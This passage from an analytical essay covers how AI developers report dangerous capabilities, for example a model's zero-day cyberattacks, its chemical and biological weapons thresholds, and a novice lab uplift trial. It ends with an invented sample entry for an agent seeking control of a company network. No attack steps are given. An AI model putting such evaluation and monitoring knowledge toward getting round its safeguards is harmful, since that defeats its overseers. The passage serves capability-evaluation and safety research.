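Even the September statement goes beyond what Astra demonstrated. The threshold requires success against "many" well-protected systems, but OpenAI's experts describe only one browser and one operating system. In Irregular's FrontierCyber tests, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These included zero-day attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Astra had no public internet access in Irregular's tests, which might explain part of the difference between Irregular's and OpenAI's findings, and the two teams may mean different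 things by "hardened".

OpenAI reasonably inferred from a few systems that Astra could break into many, since it had broken into two very different products in hours or days without advice. But that inference is about strategic capacity rather than demonstrated ability. A report that separated the two would list the systems Astra broke into, then state how confident OpenAI was that it could break into others.

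OpenAI acted up to 25 days before the completed attacks, whereas a developer that acted only on demonstrated ability would have waited for them. OpenAI paused Astra work that didn't meet stricter security rules and began to monitor every use of the model with tools. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computation being monitored, and many projects were still on hold on 18 August. The later evidence supported the precaution in this case, but we can't tell from one case how often such precautions are unnecessary.

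### Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns help for people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons. Its CB-2 threshold concerns new weapons, and whether a model could replace the rare expertise needed to develop them. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It also released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections, "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities". With that wording, Anthropic commits to safeguards without claiming that anyone has made a weapon with the model's help.

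The decision that a model has not reached CB-2 is a claim of inability, and it needs stronger evidence. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines the public case for another Anthropic model. The reviewers agree that Mythos 5.1 probably doesn't reach CB-2, but they find the evidence thin. Most of it comes from experts who judged the model's advice. There may have been fewer than ten of them, and only three assessed its help with chemical weapons. In an automated test of designing RNA sequences, people had two to three hours, while the model had a million tokens. The reviewers estimate that people had two to ten times the model's resources, and they ask Anthropic to show how the model's score changes with a larger budget. They also criticise the lack of an outside assessment.

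Anthropic sometimes reaches a negative finding by comparing a model with a stronger one. It concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 was below its threshold for automating AI research because Sonnet 5 scored lower than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test. This saves a lot of work, and it is sound if the stronger model is below the threshold and the tests cover the skills that matter. But if evaluators underestimated Mythos 5, the conclusion about Sonnet 5 rests on the same mistake.

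A threshold's wording can also change. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that CB-2 used to refer to assisting moderately resourced teams with expert support, and now requires that a model be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but on its face, replacing world-leading specialists is harder than assisting a team, so readers can't compare "not reached" results without knowing which version applied to each. *Section 2*, an online summary of the results for Claude Mythos Preview, adds that Anthropic's current policy puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. A clear record of the underlying evidence is therefore more important, since there may be no threshold result for outsiders to check.

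### The novice biology trial

In the laboratory trial mentioned at the start, four of the 77 novices who could use mid-2025 models completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 who couldn't (6.6 per cent). If one more person with a model had finished, the two rates would have been almost equal.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring such results with an uplift ratio:

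> U = performance with AI / performance without AI

U is about 0.8, with a rough 95 per cent interval from 0.2 to 3. The trial is therefore good evidence that these models didn't make novices five times as likely to finish, but it can't rule out a doubling. Researchers would need about 530 people in each group to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, and fewer than 60 to detect a fivefold rise.

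Vaccaro and colleagues warn against reading "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. They want researchers to decide beforehand what increase would be dangerous, such as a factor of five, and then test whether the result is below it. For a pathogen that could kill millions, even a doubling might be too much.

So few people finished in either group that the main result is also a poor measure of partial progress. If the models had helped most novices get halfway instead of failing at the first step, the number who completed the whole sequence might not have changed. Together with the protocol-writing study that CSIS cites, the trial does show that a model's help with written instructions doesn't automatically carry over to lab work.

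None of this shows what people could do with later models. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift for a new model from its benchmark scores, using data from earlier trials. That requires several trials with models of different strength, because one result can't show how uplift changes as models improve. The trial also doesn't cover experts, or novices with more time and training.

OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology, the level for helping novices create known threats, because it exceeded the preset thresholds on three of four written tests. The company calls this a precaution and says laboratory studies might change its view. A report can state both that novices showed no clear gain in laboratory work with mid-2025 models and that nobody has ruled out a gain with Astra.

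### The case for keeping the claims apart

Claims about demonstrated ability and strategic capacity rest on different evidence. An outsider can check demonstrated ability by reading the logs or repeating the runs. To check strategic capacity, she also has to consider which tools an attacker could add, what an insider might reveal and whether the agent was trying. If a report says only that an agent "has" or "lacks" a capability, she can't tell how to check the claim.

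The claims can also be wrong for different reasons. A record of success can be misleading because of luck, memorised solutions or a faulty scorer, while an estimate of capacity can be wrong because nobody thought of a better plan. Someone who finds that a scorer accepted failed runs should lower the recorded success rate, but has learned nothing about whether a better scaffold exists.

Strategic capacity also changes when the available information changes. Suppose someone publishes an administrator's password for the kind of network the agent attacked. An attacker who uses the agent can now do more, although the agent and its test record haven't changed. If a company replaces its passwords, the attacker can do less. A score that combined capacity with demonstrated ability would have to change without any new run, and readers wouldn't know why. The same point applies to the distinction between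 a priori and empirical ability, which concerns what an agent learns before and during play.

Reporting the two separately also makes safeguards easier to revise. Safeguards that respond to something an agent has done are hard to dispute, while those based on what it might do are easier to relax when evidence improves. If a developer records which claim each safeguard rests on, it can remove a precaution against a possible danger without appearing to deny a demonstrated one.

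### The case against

A claim about an agent's capacity can be pure speculation if no trials support it. An evaluator can always imagine a better tool or a cleverer plan, so no number of failures would prove her wrong. Putting a number on the claim may make it more misleading. Goemans and colleagues use a qualitative limit on risk because a numerical one would seem more rigorous than current methods justify, and giving an agent a "20 per cent" chance against an untested defence has the same problem.

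Making the estimate testable would help. A developer could predict that no outside team will exceed a 50 per cent success rate on its simulated network within six months, and invite teams to try. If one reached 80 per cent in the second month, everyone could see that the estimate was wrong. After a few years of such predictions, readers would know whether to trust the developer's estimates. This method doesn't work for catastrophes, because nobody can wait to see whether the prediction fails.

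Two numbers also let people choose the convenient one. OpenAI's results on 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge show how much can depend on this. Experts set a level of 80 per cent, and Astra refused many of the questions:

| Treatment of refusals | Astra's score | Above the 80% level? |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 63% | No |
| Leave them out | 86% | Yes |
| Count them as successes | 90% | Yes |

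OpenAI reports the lowest and highest figures. The middle one can be derived from them, using the method that the biosecurity organisation SecureBio applied in its own tests of Astra. A company that wanted to avoid safeguards could quote 63 per cent. OpenAI used the 90 per cent figure, as it had done for earlier models. A fixed rule about which number counts protected the decision. If OpenAI had published only one number, somebody would still have had to choose it, and readers wouldn't have seen that choice.

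Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies they studied have written policies that use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions such as pausing development. With that much discretion, a developer could publish separate claims about strategic capacity and demonstrated ability without acting on either.

Publishing detailed test conditions may also help attackers, because describing the setup that made an agent dangerous partly explains how to reproduce it. OpenAI withheld the names of the products that Astra had broken into while their makers were repairing them. A public report may therefore have to leave out details that an outside auditor should see.

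These objections justify limiting how developers state capacity, but not omitting it. A developer that publishes only its test record still has to decide what customers may do with the agent, and that decision depends on an estimate of capacity even if no one writes it down. Separate reporting is worth the effort if the developer decides in advance which claim triggers which safeguard.

### A sample entry

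The entry below is for the invented agent and its goal of taking over a company's network. All the figures are invented except the intervals, which follow from the numbers of runs.

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Agent | Version 4.1 of the model as released, with a command line and a notebook |
| Goal | Administrator rights over a whole company network within 48 hours, starting from one employee's account, without human help |
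| Demonstrated ability | On a simulated network of 20 machines without defenders, the agent reached the restricted file in 3 of 10 runs (95% interval: 7 to 65%). With a shared password in its instructions, it did so in 8 of 10 (44 to 97%). |
| Failures and gaps | The agent refused in 4 of the 7 failed runs without the password. Nobody has rerun these with a helpful-only version or tested the agent against security staff. |
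| Strategic capacity | The agent could probably take over some real companies that have no security team. Five engineers who read the logs put its chance against a company with such a team at between 2 and 30% per attempt. |
| Premises | Real networks have similar weaknesses. No customer equips the agent much better than the red team did. |
| Inability claim | None for company networks in general. If the central server has no connection to any machine the agent can reach, the agent can't read the file over the network, whatever it knows. |
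| Valid until | 1 March, or the release of a better scaffold, whichever comes first. This applies to the capacity estimate only. |
| Action | Because of the demonstrated ability, only verified customers get the command line. Because of the capacity estimate, the developer monitors every session until it has tested the agent against defenders. |

The runs with the password belong under demonstrated ability, because the evaluators watched the agent succeed with that information. The capacity estimate should account for whether a real attacker would have the password. The engineers' range of 2 to 30 per cent shows how far five people disagree. It is not a confidence interval, and ten more runs on the undefended network would do little to narrow it.
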